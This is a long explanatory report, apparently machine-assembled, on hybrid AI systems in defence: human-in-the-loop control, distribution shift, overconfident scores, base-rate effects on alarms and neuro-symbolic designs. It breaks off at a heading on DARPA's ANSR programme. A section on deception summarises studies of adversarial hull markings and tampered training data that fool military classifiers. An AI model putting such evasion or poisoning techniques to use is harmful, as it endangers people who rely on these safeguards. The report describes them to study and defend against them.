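# Hybrid AI systems in defence and the reliability of human-machine teams

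## What a hybrid AI system is and why armed forces want one

A hybrid AI system combines a learned model, which is software that learns from data, with rules written by people, human supervisors, or both. Engineers train a learned model on examples rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Image classifiers, which label pictures, and language models, which produce text, are both learned models. A rule-based component applies conditions and actions that people have written, such as "sound the alarm if an unregistered aircraft enters this zone", and an inspector can read it line by line.

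Armed forces want learned models for work that written rules handle badly, especially interpreting images, signals and reports. But nobody can fully predict how such a model will behave on inputs unlike its training examples. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) observe that militaries have little incentive to field weapons they do not understand or fully control. The usual remedy is to combine the model with rules, safety monitors and people, in the hope that the whole system will be more dependable than the model alone.

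### From sensor to action

Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that soldiers and companies recently tried out an anti-drone turret at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. The turret needs a person's authorisation to act. A similar but hypothetical post, guarding a supply depot, shows how the parts of a hybrid system fit together.

The sensors are a radar and a camera on a mast. The radar detects an object 900 metres away, approaching at 15 metres a second, and the camera turns towards it. This stage produces a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and heading, and a stream of images in which the object is perhaps forty pixels wide.

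The images go to the classifier, a learned model. It computes a score for each of its three labels, here 0.91 for "quadcopter", 0.06 for "bird" and 0.03 for "fixed-wing aircraft", and passes on the top label and its score without an explanation. It would assign one of these labels even to an object of a fourth type. The 0.91 can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects scoring around 0.9 are labelled correctly.

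The rule layer then receives the label, the score and the track, and recommends firing if five conditions hold: the label is "quadcopter", the score is at least 0.85, the object is within 600 metres and closing, the schedule shows no friendly flight at that place and time, and the line of fire does not cross the road. A lawyer or a safety engineer can read these conditions before anyone switches the post on. But the rule layer never receives the pictures, so if a large gull has been labelled "quadcopter", the rules can all work as intended and still produce a wrong recommendation.

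The operator sees the image, the track, the label, the score and the recommendation on a screen. At 15 metres a second, the object will cover the last 600 metres in 40 seconds. She may also have information that is missing from the software. For example, the neighbouring unit may have telephoned an hour ago to say that it would send blood supplies by drone, and nobody entered the flight in the schedule. If she approves the recommendation, the turret receives a command to fire, and a log records each step.

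Each stage passes on less information than it receives. A patch of image 40 pixels wide becomes one word and one number, and five conditions become one recommendation. A later stage can correct an earlier one only if it has information the earlier stage lacked or uses the same information better. In principle, the operator can correct the system in either way, because she remembers the telephone call and can look at the picture herself, but she has only 40 seconds to do so.

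### Who decides, and at which step

As described, the post keeps a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each action before it happens. Changing one setting puts her on the loop instead, so that the turret fires when the 40 seconds run out unless she presses a stop button. The sensors, classifier, rules and screen stay the same, but her inaction now leads to a shot instead of preventing one. Under full autonomy, which defence writers also call "human out of the loop", nobody supervises the post in real time. People make their decisions beforehand, when they set its limits and switch it on.

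Definitions of autonomy and human control vary. Thales' *Human-Machine Teaming*, a white paper from the defence company's British arm, associates full autonomy mostly with tightly bounded scenarios that people have approved in advance. It describes the human in the loop as keeping full control over "key decisions". This is looser than requiring a human to approve every action, because someone must first choose which decisions are key.

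All three terms concern the final step, when a weapon either fires or doesn't. Research on automation provides a finer scale. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a machine independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others.

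| Function | At the invented depot post | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar detects, camera turns | Full |
| Analysing information | Classifier labels and scores the object | Full |
| Selecting a decision | Rule layer recommends, operator approves or refuses | Partial |
| Carrying out the action | Turret aims and fires after approval | Nearly full |

At a second post, a soldier watches the raw video, identifies drones by eye and orders the turret to fire. Both posts have a human in the loop, but the soldier makes the identification, while the operator at the depot judges one that a machine has already made. She makes that judgement late, with a number displayed beside the identification.

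An older ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank also covers the decision step. At its fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At its sixth, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The border between in the loop and on the loop runs between these two steps. Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automation changes what people do and does not merely reduce their work, so crossing this border to get a faster response may be a bigger change than it looks to an engineer. They therefore judge a design first by its effects on the people who use it: their workload, their grasp of the situation, their complacency and the decline of their skills.

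The four functions also help distinguish a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon system. A decision-support system recommends, ranks or summarises and leaves the decision to a person. COA-GPT, an experimental US Army planning tool, is one such system. Staff convey their intent, for example by drawing on a shared map, and the software generates courses of action for them to compare. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a July 2026 release from the American military's media service, DVIDS, claims that the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. An autonomous weapon system covers the whole chain. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

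The distinction between decision-support and autonomous systems is clear on paper, but in use it depends on what the person does with the recommendation. Defense One (2026), reporting on research with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, quoted the worry that officers might "delegate decision-making authority" to decision-support software. If an officer approves every recommendation without reading it, the system becomes close to autonomous even though its code hasn't changed. Even a careful officer chooses only among the options on the screen, and so doesn't consider plans that the software failed to generate.

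### The argument from complementary strengths

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts made the classic case for dividing work between people and machines, in a report on air-traffic control that listed what each does better. People were better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines at speed, repetition and calculation. Image classifiers have since made machines better at some kinds of pattern perception, so the list needs updating as technology changes, but the basic argument that each should do what it does better has hardly changed.

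Its present-day versions differ mainly in emphasis. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024), a research paper on army command posts, has AI handle large datasets and explore many possible outcomes, while people supply common sense and intuition about the task and deal with ethical dilemmas. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024) says the human advantage lies in tacit knowledge and context. He writes that software may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image without understanding why they are there or what mission their commander has probably given them. Thales, which sells such systems, proposes to combine human ethical reasoning, creativity and contextual understanding with the speed and consistency of machines.

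One reason to include rules in a hybrid system is that people can inspect them, which they cannot do with a learned model. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, justified its explainable AI programme by warning that learning systems would be "unable to explain their decisions and actions to human users" (quoted in Ryseff). It also funds neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. Including people means that someone is accountable for the result. Thales ties human control to responsibility for decisions "up to and including" the use of lethal force. General James Rainey, then head of US Army Futures Command, spoke in 2023 of preserving soldiers for ethical decision-making in combat and promised, "We're never going to offload that on a robot" (C4ISRNET, *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*, 2023).

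Armed forces also have more practical motives. Losses in recent wars have been enormous; Ukraine alone was reportedly losing over 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Rickli and colleagues describe armed forces under pressure to field large numbers of cheap machines and to keep soldiers out of the most lethal places. Rainey gave the example of a river crossing, where he did not want to rely on the soldiers on the assault bridge to find the enemy. Greater autonomy could also help machines survive when the enemy cuts their communications, speed up operations and reduce the mental load on the people running them. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) warns that forces that do not adopt human-machine teaming risk losing their edge to competitors that do.

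These motives conflict with the promise of careful supervision. In an analysis summarised by Military Times, retired American soldiers Dave Rowland and Brian Hester expect soldiers to progress from operating single machines to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole autonomous formations. They say a brigade cannot expand its use of autonomous vehicles if each one needs a soldier continuously controlling it. That is surely right as a matter of numbers, but it means the saving in soldiers comes from giving each machine less human attention, while the safety case relies on that attention to catch the machine's errors.

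### What the parts must do for one another

Complementary strengths justify dividing up a task, but they do not by themselves show that the combination is safe. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that each part catches the others' errors.

Invented figures can illustrate this assumption. Suppose the depot's classifier wrongly labels 50 harmless objects as quadcopters in a year. The rule layer stops 80% of these, which leaves 10. If the operator also stops 80% of what reaches her, 2 wrongful shots remain. But the 10 errors that get past the rules all have a high score, a threatening course and no entry in the schedule, and they are probably also the ones that look most like a drone on the screen. If the operator stops only 20% of them, 8 wrongful shots remain. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates gives the right result only if the operator is as good at catching the errors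 that get past the rules as she is at catching errors in general.

When the classifier labels an attacking drone "bird", the rule layer makes no recommendation and the operator's screen shows no alert. She could catch the error only by watching the sky or the raw video, which is the work the system was meant to take over.

Ryseff, an analyst at the research organisation RAND who advocates combining people with AI, warns that people's instincts about working with AI are often wrong, and that the resulting teams can perform worse than the algorithm alone. He suggests, among other things, choosing a machine whose skills make up for the person's weaknesses. A model that finds badly hidden roadside bombs will score well in tests but add little, because soldiers spot those bombs anyway. A model that detects far fewer bombs, but only ones that soldiers would miss, would be worth more to the unit.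 Buyers who test the model on its own will therefore pick the wrong one. In *Human-AI Teaming*, Quandt draws the same general lesson from a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, that a team can perform badly even if its members perform well individually.

The word "team" is contested here. In defence writing, human-machine teaming usually means dividing a task between people and machines that can respond to each other. Rickli and colleagues find that much of what is called teaming does not meet this description. Their test case is a drone operator whose image-recognition software identifies a target for the artillery. This arrangement fits the British defence ministry's description of teaming, "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence … and robotics into warfighting systems", but it lacks two-way communication, a shared understanding of the situation and flexible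 reassignment of tasks. They place Project Maven, the American programme for flagging objects in surveillance footage, which gave rise to the Maven Smart System, somewhere between a tool and a collaborator. The objection matters in practice because the depot operator cannot ask the classifier whether it took account of the wings, and information from the telephone call does not reach the classifier.

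RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), sponsored by US Army Futures Command, examines the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI for specific combat tasks. RAND concludes that impressive demonstrations of AI do not mean that armies can adopt it smoothly, and that lessons from civilian life will need substantial adaptation to military settings. The study starts with how people learn to work well together. In the best small units, one soldier recognises another's silhouette and gait in the dark, and the best staffs absorb their commander's style and needs over time. Such cohesion is hard to build even among humans. It takes long practice with colleagues whose habits stay roughly constant, whereas a software update can change a learned model's behaviour overnight.

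Heavier use of machines may also erode the human skills that a human-machine team depends on. An analyst who no longer practises reading images, for example, is less likely to notice when a classifier has misclassified one. Thales lists complacency, over-reliance and skill fade among the risks of its own approach, along with the opposite risk that operators who distrust a system will not use it. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a separate RAND report on intelligence analysis, recommends that the US Department of the Air Force plan against the loss of analysts' skills, for example by building datasets for training analysts.

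Recent trials are somewhat encouraging on workload. In a two-week simulation by the US Army Research Laboratory, 13 soldiers ran a mixed formation of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft against an opposing force controlled by people. Military Times reports that the soldiers adapted quickly and that their ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions grew more complex. Thirteen people in a simulator are a small sample for drawing conclusions about a brigade, and stable workload ratings do not show that the soldiers would have noticed a machine's mistakes. Another study from the same laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance, listed trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and mental load as topics that still need research. The Army also has not decided what should happen when a machine encounters circumstances it was not programmed to handle.

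## How learned models fail in military conditions

A learned model processes unfamiliar inputs in the same way as familiar ones and returns an answer in the usual form, so the depot's classifier would give even a weather balloon one of its three labels. In peacetime, engineers can find many such errors and retrain the model. In war, they have less time to do so, conditions change faster, and an enemy benefits from the errors.

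### New terrain, weather and equipment

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example when fog lowers the contrast of every image. In a label shift, some classes become more or less common, or a new class appears, while each existing class looks the same. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct label changes, for example when the enemy starts to carry mortars in the same white pickups that farmers drive. All of these can happen in a week of fighting, as a unit moves from desert into a town, the enemy fields a new drone and most civilians leave.

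A model learns whatever features separate the labels in its training examples, including accidental ones. If every armoured vehicle in the training pictures stands on grass, the model can learn to use the grass to help identify them. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point to this weakness in MSTAR, an American collection of radar images from the 1990s. More than half of the research on recognising targets in radar images still relies on MSTAR. Its ten vehicle types stand on flat grass, and current models score close to 99% on it.

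The team, from China's National University of Defense Technology, built a harder collection of more than 190,000 aerial radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. They then changed one condition at a time between training and testing. For two of their own laboratory's models, the results depended heavily on which condition changed.

| Change between training and test images | SARATR-X | HDANet |
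|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 89.1% |
| Different radar band | 89.2% | 79.5% |
| Steeper viewing angle | 39.9% | 32.9% |
| Vehicle seen from other directions | 26.4% | 16.4% |
| City, factory and woodland instead of open ground | 19.5% | 33.6% |

SARATR-X identified 2.7% of the vehicles in woodland alone, roughly what guessing among 40 types would achieve. Trees add their own radar echoes, and buildings cast radar shadows across the vehicles. The models in the last row also had fewer training images, about 20,000 instead of 68,000, but that explains little of the fall, because SARATR-X kept 89.2% accuracy across radar bands after training on about 28,000. The test is deliberately harsh, and a sensible army would train on more than sand and bare soil, but it still could not collect images of an enemy's new vehicle in every landscape before the fighting starts.

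Bad weather also makes learned models less accurate. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, a study funded by DARPA and the US Army, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find pedestrians, vehicles and other objects in simulated drone images of a city in clear weather. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of objects it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.68 in clear weather, but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on three sets of images with mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and leaves. A model trained mainly on snow scored higher on the first two sets, at 0.57 and 0.32, but was still unreliable in some bad weather.

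### Why average test accuracy misleads

A test score is an average over the mix of conditions in the test, and each operation has its own mix. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time on open ground and 60% of the time in woodland. If 90% of the test images show open ground and the rest show woodland, the classifier scores about 95% on the test, but it is right only 60% of the time for a unit fighting in woodland.

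Average scores can also rank the wrong model first. A buyer who looked only at ordinary test accuracy would choose SARATR-X over HDANet, yet HDANet did considerably better when the scene changed. Averages can hide variation in false alarms too. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested a method for spotting disguised uncrewed boats by the way they move. The method wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall but 12.3% of those by recreational craft, so a naval base next to a marina would have a much higher false alarm rate than the overall figure suggests.

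### When hostile objects are rare

Even if a classifier's error rates stay the same in the field, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common hostile objects are. Suppose 10,000 objects pass a sensor and 100 of them are hostile. The classifier detects 95% of the hostile objects, which gives 95 correct alarms. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which gives 198 false alarms. About 32% of its 293 alarms are therefore correct.

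The general formula, with *p* for the hostile share of all objects, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, is:

correct share of alarms = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If *d* stays at 95% and *f* at 2%, the result changes steeply with *p*. The counts below are averages over many repetitions, so some are fractions.

| Hostile objects among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
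|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.95 | about 200 | 0.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row. In a test during an offensive, with 1,000 hostile objects in a sample of 10,000, five in six alarms would be right. At a quiet depot behind the lines, where 10 objects in 10,000 are hostile, more than 95 in 100 alarms would be wrong, and people would still have to review them. For half the depot's alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

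Overall accuracy hides the problem. In the original example, the classifier classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly, or 98%. A device that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but would miss every attack.

Distribution shift makes alarms less reliable. If new terrain cuts the detection rate to 70% and raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the same 100 hostile and 9,900 non-hostile objects produce 70 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct drops from 32% to about 12%.

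### Confidence scores in a new environment

Users of a well-calibrated model could anticipate some of these failures, because its scores would fall along with its accuracy. But calibration depends on how common each type of object is, as well as on how the objects look. Suppose engineers tuned the depot's classifier on pictures half of which showed quadcopters, and a score of 0.91 on those pictures meant a 91% chance of a quadcopter, or odds of about ten to one. At a post where only one object in 100 is a quadcopter, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the same score means only about a 9% chance, yet it still clears the rule layer's threshold of 0.85.

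Models' confidence scores often stay high even as changes in appearance make the models less accurate. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, measured this on real recordings from a radar pointed at the sea. They trained eight detectors on recordings from four levels of sea roughness and tested each on 70 recordings made under other conditions. They estimated each detector's error rate from its average confidence, so that an average of 0.9 implied a 10% error rate, and compared the estimate with the true rate. The estimates were off by about 32 percentage points, a figure that gives equal weight to each band of true error rates so that the many easy recordings don't hide the bad ones. The estimates understated the error rate most where the detectors performed worst.

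Engineers can recalibrate a model if they have labelled examples from the new conditions. In war they seldom do, because an unidentified echo may vanish before anyone can check what it was. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) likewise calls recalibration without such labels difficult, since the standard techniques assume a labelled sample from the same conditions. Better calibration also does not restore accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an experiment on foggy street scenes where an adjustment improved the confidence scores, but fog still made the model worse at locating objects. Well-calibrated scores would still be useful, because an operator could stop relying on a model when its confidence fell to 40%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on models for satellite images, suggests a trade-off, because the output method that was least overconfident when conditions shifted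 had comparable accuracy but poorer calibration on clean images.

Zang and colleagues propose a better way to estimate the detector's error rate. Their method compares the detector's output probabilities over a batch of echoes with the proportions of targets and background in the training data, and calculates how much probability would have to move to turn one into the other. A large mismatch suggests a high error rate. The best version came within about 2 points of the true error rate, which is accurate enough for an operator to see that the detector needs retraining.

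However, the method can miss errors that cancel out, as Zang and colleagues acknowledge. If a detector misses 50 boats and mistakes 50 waves for boats, the totals look right and the method may not detect the problem. The method also uses the training data's share of targets as its reference, so a large real change in that share, such as the arrival of a fleet, would register as error. Because it produces one estimate for a whole batch, it cannot identify which alarms are false.

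### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag individual inputs that are unlike the training data, so that the system can withhold an answer or request help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors instead check whether an input produces unusual features inside the model or a low-confidence prediction. A new attack drone with the outline of a quadcopter can pass unnoticed because it produces ordinary features and a high-confidence prediction, while a familiar quadcopter against a sunset may trigger the detector. Tuning cannot remove all of these errors, because the model learned only the features that separated its original labels, and those features may not distinguish familiar objects from new ones.

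The warning also has to arrive in time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore evaluates tools for detecting shift by their delay as well as their accuracy. A slow warning may still be useful for a search-and-rescue drone, but the depot operator needs a warning within 40 seconds.

Many systems use a simpler safeguard, which is to ignore any detection below a fixed confidence threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold on familiar data, where they can choose a miss rate such as 5%. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that this rate is not guaranteed once conditions change. Out-of-distribution detectors and confidence estimates are worth having because they catch some gross failures, such as a blinded camera or an input unlike anything in training. They are weakest against wrong answers that look normal, which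 an enemy will try to produce.

### Deception and tampered data

Soldiers have long used camouflage and decoys against human observers. Learned models have a further weakness, because patterns that mean nothing to a person can change their output. Reifschneider tested this digitally on a camera system that guards a harbour against uncrewed boats. Computer-designed hull markings hid a boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the simulated attacker knew less about the model. None of the 420 variants made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless.

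If the camera misses a boat that the radar can see, the mismatch can trigger an alarm. An ordinary disguise causes no mismatch, because a boat that looks like a fishing vessel appears on both sensors with a harmless label. An out-of-distribution detector is also unlikely to flag the boat, since it resembles the fishing vessels in the training data. Houthi forces have already used fishing boats as camouflage for attacks in the Red Sea. Reifschneider did not measure how often the camera system mislabels disguised boats, so the size of this risk is unclear.

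Digital tests probably overstate the danger from markings designed to fool learned models. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed markings that had worked in simulation, photographed them from above and detected no effect. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the simulated rate was 12.1%.

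An enemy can also tamper with data, either by feeding false signals to sensors during an operation or by altering or mislabelling training examples so that a model learns a wrong association. Ordinary tests may miss this if it affects only rare inputs. War makes such tampering easier, because armies that retrain quickly on captured or public footage use material the enemy can influence. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an article from a British AI-security programme, lists manipulation, spoofing and degraded data among the normal conditions of defence work and warns that human oversight cannot always keep pace with them. This judgement is reasonable, but the article offers no measurements, and there is less evidence on tampering than on terrain or weather.

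### Fluent false statements

Language models' errors are harder to spot than a wrong image label, which someone can check against the picture. These models generate text by predicting likely continuations from patterns in their training data, and a likely sentence can be false. When a model lacks a fact, it can still produce a name, number or source in the right form, so the error reads as smoothly as a true statement. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* gives this explanation in its account of a chatbot that reportedly misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo.

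Military work exposes models to several causes of such errors at once. The facts an analyst needs may be secret or only hours old, and so missing from the training data. Reports contradict one another. A unit without a reliable connection may have to run a smaller model on its own hardware. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine leading models on military decisions, criticises earlier tests for assuming perfect intelligence and ignoring limits on time and field hardware. It reports severe gaps in the models' abilities that those tests had missed.

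Specialised vocabulary is another difficulty. Park, In and colleagues (2026) argue in *SALUTE*, a project of Korea University and the defence company Hanwha Systems, that general-purpose models remain limited where precise terms and background knowledge matter. They trained a model on American doctrine and defence news and built a test with 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones. They kept only questions answerable from a source document. This makes the scoring fair, but it excludes a common situation in intelligence work, where no document contains the answer and the right response is to admit that. The score therefore does not measure how often a model will invent something in a real report.

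Even a low rate of serious falsehoods would matter at the current scale of use. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months, and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If one answer in a thousand contained a serious falsehood, ten million prompts would produce 10,000 such answers.

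### Compared with people and older software

Defenders of learned models reply that people and older software also make mistakes. An army that rejects a classifier still has to watch the sky, so it is fair to compare the model with whatever it would replace.

The evidence partly supports this reply. Conventional radar detectors rely on a statistical model of background echoes that engineers choose in advance, and Zang and colleagues note that they perform poorly when the real sea doesn't match it. Learned detectors have outperformed them in complex conditions. Human watchkeepers also have serious limits. Reifschneider cites a simulated camera watch in which two-thirds of operators missed a conspicuous event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. A classifier that finds 95% of hostile objects could be a large improvement on a tired sentry, even if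 most of its alarms are false.

But the reply holds only if someone has compared the model with sentries under the conditions of the operation. A laboratory score for the model and an anecdote about sentries are not enough. Testers should run both in the same fog, woodland and long quiet nights, and count false alarms as well as misses. They should also check whether errors occur together. Fifty sentries will probably not all misjudge the same drone, but fifty posts with the same classifier may all mislabel it, and an enemy who discovers the weakness at one post can exploit it at the others.

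## Joining learned models to explicit rules and exact checks

If a classifier mislabels a certain kind of boat, an engineer can collect more pictures and retrain it. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for proposals for the research programme of that name, warns that retraining is almost the only repair available for learned models and may not remove the defect. Written rules are easier to repair because an engineer can correct the faulty line and see exactly what has changed.

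Neuro-symbolic AI tries to combine learned models with explicit rules. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024), a survey supported by the US Department of Defense, gives the general form roughly as *y* = *g*(*f*(*x*), *z*), where *f*(*x*) is the network's output for an input *x*, *z* is a rule or other written knowledge, and *g* is whatever combines them. Since *g* can be nearly anything, a buyer can tell little from the label about what a system guarantees. Three designs are common, and each fails at a different point.

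| Design | Input | Output | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for a reasoner | Sensor data | Conclusions that follow from written rules | The learned model supplies a false fact |
| Rules as a training penalty | Examples and rules | A trained network, usually run without the rules | The network breaks a rule on new inputs, or satisfies it while misreading the scene |
| Proposal and exact check | A problem and a test that any answer must pass | An answer that passes, or no answer | The test leaves out something that matters |

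### Turning sensor data into facts

The depot post is a simple case in which the rule layer uses the classifier's label as a fact. Researchers have built more elaborate versions for drones. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) uses a logic-programming system to choose a drone's actions. In *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (2025), Qian, Yang and colleagues use logical reasoning to assess whether a drone can land safely on a given spot.

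A reasoner can check more when it has more facts about a scene. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, complain that many accurate models are "simply pattern-matchers" and worry about using them where an enemy may interfere with the sensors. They propose that perception software also produce a scene graph, which records objects and the relations between them, such as a car on a road beside a house. A reasoner can then reject some impossible scenes, like a car inside a wall.

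*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that keeping perception separate from reasoning about the task makes a system easier to move to a new setting, because engineers can reuse the written knowledge and retrain less. That is plausible for a rule such as "parked cars stand on the ground", which holds in both a desert and a city. But the model that finds the cars is still subject to distribution shift, so it may supply some false facts.

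Suppose a drone must report a car if it is red, is an SUV, and is inside the search area. If the system judges each of these three facts correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With ten such facts, it gets them all right only 60% of the time. If fog cuts the accuracy of each judgement to 80%, the system gets all three facts right only 51% of the time.

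In practice, errors often coincide. For example, fog that hides a car's colour also blurs its shape. This makes a modest difference to a rule that needs every fact to be right. If each of three facts is right 95% of the time, all three are right in between 85% of cases, if the errors never coincide, and 95%, if they always do. Coinciding errors do far more damage to a rule that relies on backups. Suppose an alarm sounds if any one of three sensors detects a boat, and each sensor misses 5% of boats. If the misses are independent, all three sensors miss one boat in 8,000. If mist makes all three miss the same boats, they miss one in 20.

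The effect of a wrong fact also depends on which car the drone is looking at. If the car is the target, a red SUV in the search area, a single error makes the drone miss it, so the drone misses about 14% of its targets. A blue SUV in the same area causes a false report if the system reads its colour as red and gets the other two facts right. If the system makes that colour error 5% of the time, it wrongly reports about 4.5% of such cars. It almost never reports a blue saloon outside the area, because it would have to get all three facts wrong. Adding conditions therefore helps most against objects that are very different from the target and least against near-matches, such as a decoy or a similar civilian car.

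Designers can give the reasoner probabilities instead of yes-or-no facts, so that it withholds a conclusion when the colour is uncertain. This helps only if the probabilities are accurate, but Zang and colleagues' radar detectors were most overconfident where they performed worst.

### Using rules as a penalty during training

Rules can also shape the learned model itself. Training ordinarily reduces a task loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. Engineers can add a second term for breaking a rule:

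total loss = task loss + λ × (−log *P*(rule satisfied))

*P* is the probability, calculated from the network's outputs, that the rule holds, and λ sets how much a violation counts. The penalty is zero when *P* is 1 and grows without limit as *P* approaches 0.

For example, a network trained with the rule "every tank has tracks" might give one image a probability of 0.9 for "tank" and 0.2 for "has tracks". If the two outputs are treated as independent, the probability of a tank without tracks is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. *P* is therefore 0.28, and the penalty, with natural logarithms, is 1.27. Raising "has tracks" to 0.9 would cut the penalty to 0.09. Lowering "tank" to 0.1 and leaving "has tracks" at 0.2 would cut it to 0.08. The first correction implies that the image shows a tank and the second that it does not, but the penalty is almost the same because it measures only consistency with the rule.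 Labelled examples are needed to determine which correction is right.

*Integrating Neuro-Symbolic Approaches in Autonomous Systems* (Speranzon, 2025), a presentation from the defence company Lockheed Martin, describes a related method that gives each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and trains the network to raise it. Speranzon's team used the method to label places in a three-dimensional map, such as kitchens and bedrooms, from the objects in them. He reports that performance declined gradually with 10 to 1,000 times less labelled data. That would be valuable to an army with only a few pictures of an enemy's new vehicle, though recognising kitchens is a much easier task. The team got its rules about which objects belong in which rooms from a language model, so part of the explicit knowledge came from another learned model.

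Speranzon also points out that this method removes the logic once training ends. Nothing then prevents the network from reporting a tank without tracks in an unfamiliar image. The penalty makes violations less likely on inputs like the training examples but does not guarantee that the next answer will follow the rules. He suggests keeping the rules in use after training to check whether the network's answers are consistent.

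### Right answers from misread concepts

A network can satisfy every rule and still misread the concepts the rules refer to. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) analyses these "reasoning shortcuts". In one example, a self-driving car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the network can confuse the two and still make the right decision. The confusion becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency.

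A military supply vehicle could have the same fault. Suppose its rule is "halt if there is a person or a barrier ahead", and engineers train the network only on whether the vehicle should have halted. The correct answer is to halt for a person, a barrier or both, and to go if there is neither. A network that mistakes every person for a barrier and every barrier for a person would still give the correct answer in all four cases, so no number of halt-or-go examples can expose the mistake. If the army then changes the rule so that vehicles may push through light barriers but must halt for people, the vehicle will halt for barriers and drive at people, although the new rule is correct as written.

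Shortcuts also weaken one of the main arguments for explicit logic. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* argues that users who can inspect a system's reasoning will better judge when to reject its advice. But the vehicle's log would show valid reasoning from "barrier ahead" to "halt", so an inspector would find the error only by comparing the log with the scene.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves in at least some training images, marking each person and barrier. Engineers can also train the network on several tasks with different rules, chosen so that swapping two concepts may work in one task but gives wrong answers in another. Both remedies take time and labelled data, which the rules were partly meant to save. Testers can at least score the intermediate facts separately from the final decisions.

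### Proposing an answer and checking it exactly

Checking whether a route enters a forbidden zone is simple geometry, and much easier than finding a good route across a city. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) defines a keep-out zone as a polygon on the map, with a start and end time if necessary. A learned model can propose any route, and the checker enforces the rule by rejecting routes that cross the polygon while the zone is active.

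This design offers the strongest guarantee of the three, because every accepted route obeys the rule no matter how poor the model is. But the guarantee applies only to the calculated route and the stored map. If jamming shifts the drone's estimate of its own position by 50 metres, the drone can fly through the zone while its calculated path stays outside. Engineers can add a margin around the zone, but they have to know how large the error may be.

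A checker may also reject every option. Speranzon describes drones whose actions have written preconditions. For example, a drone may start a search only if it is in the assigned area and has enough fuel. One of his slides shows a situation in which no action meets its preconditions. A survey drone can then wait for instructions, but an operator with 40 seconds to stop an attack needs some answer.

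### What DARPA's ANSR programme has shown

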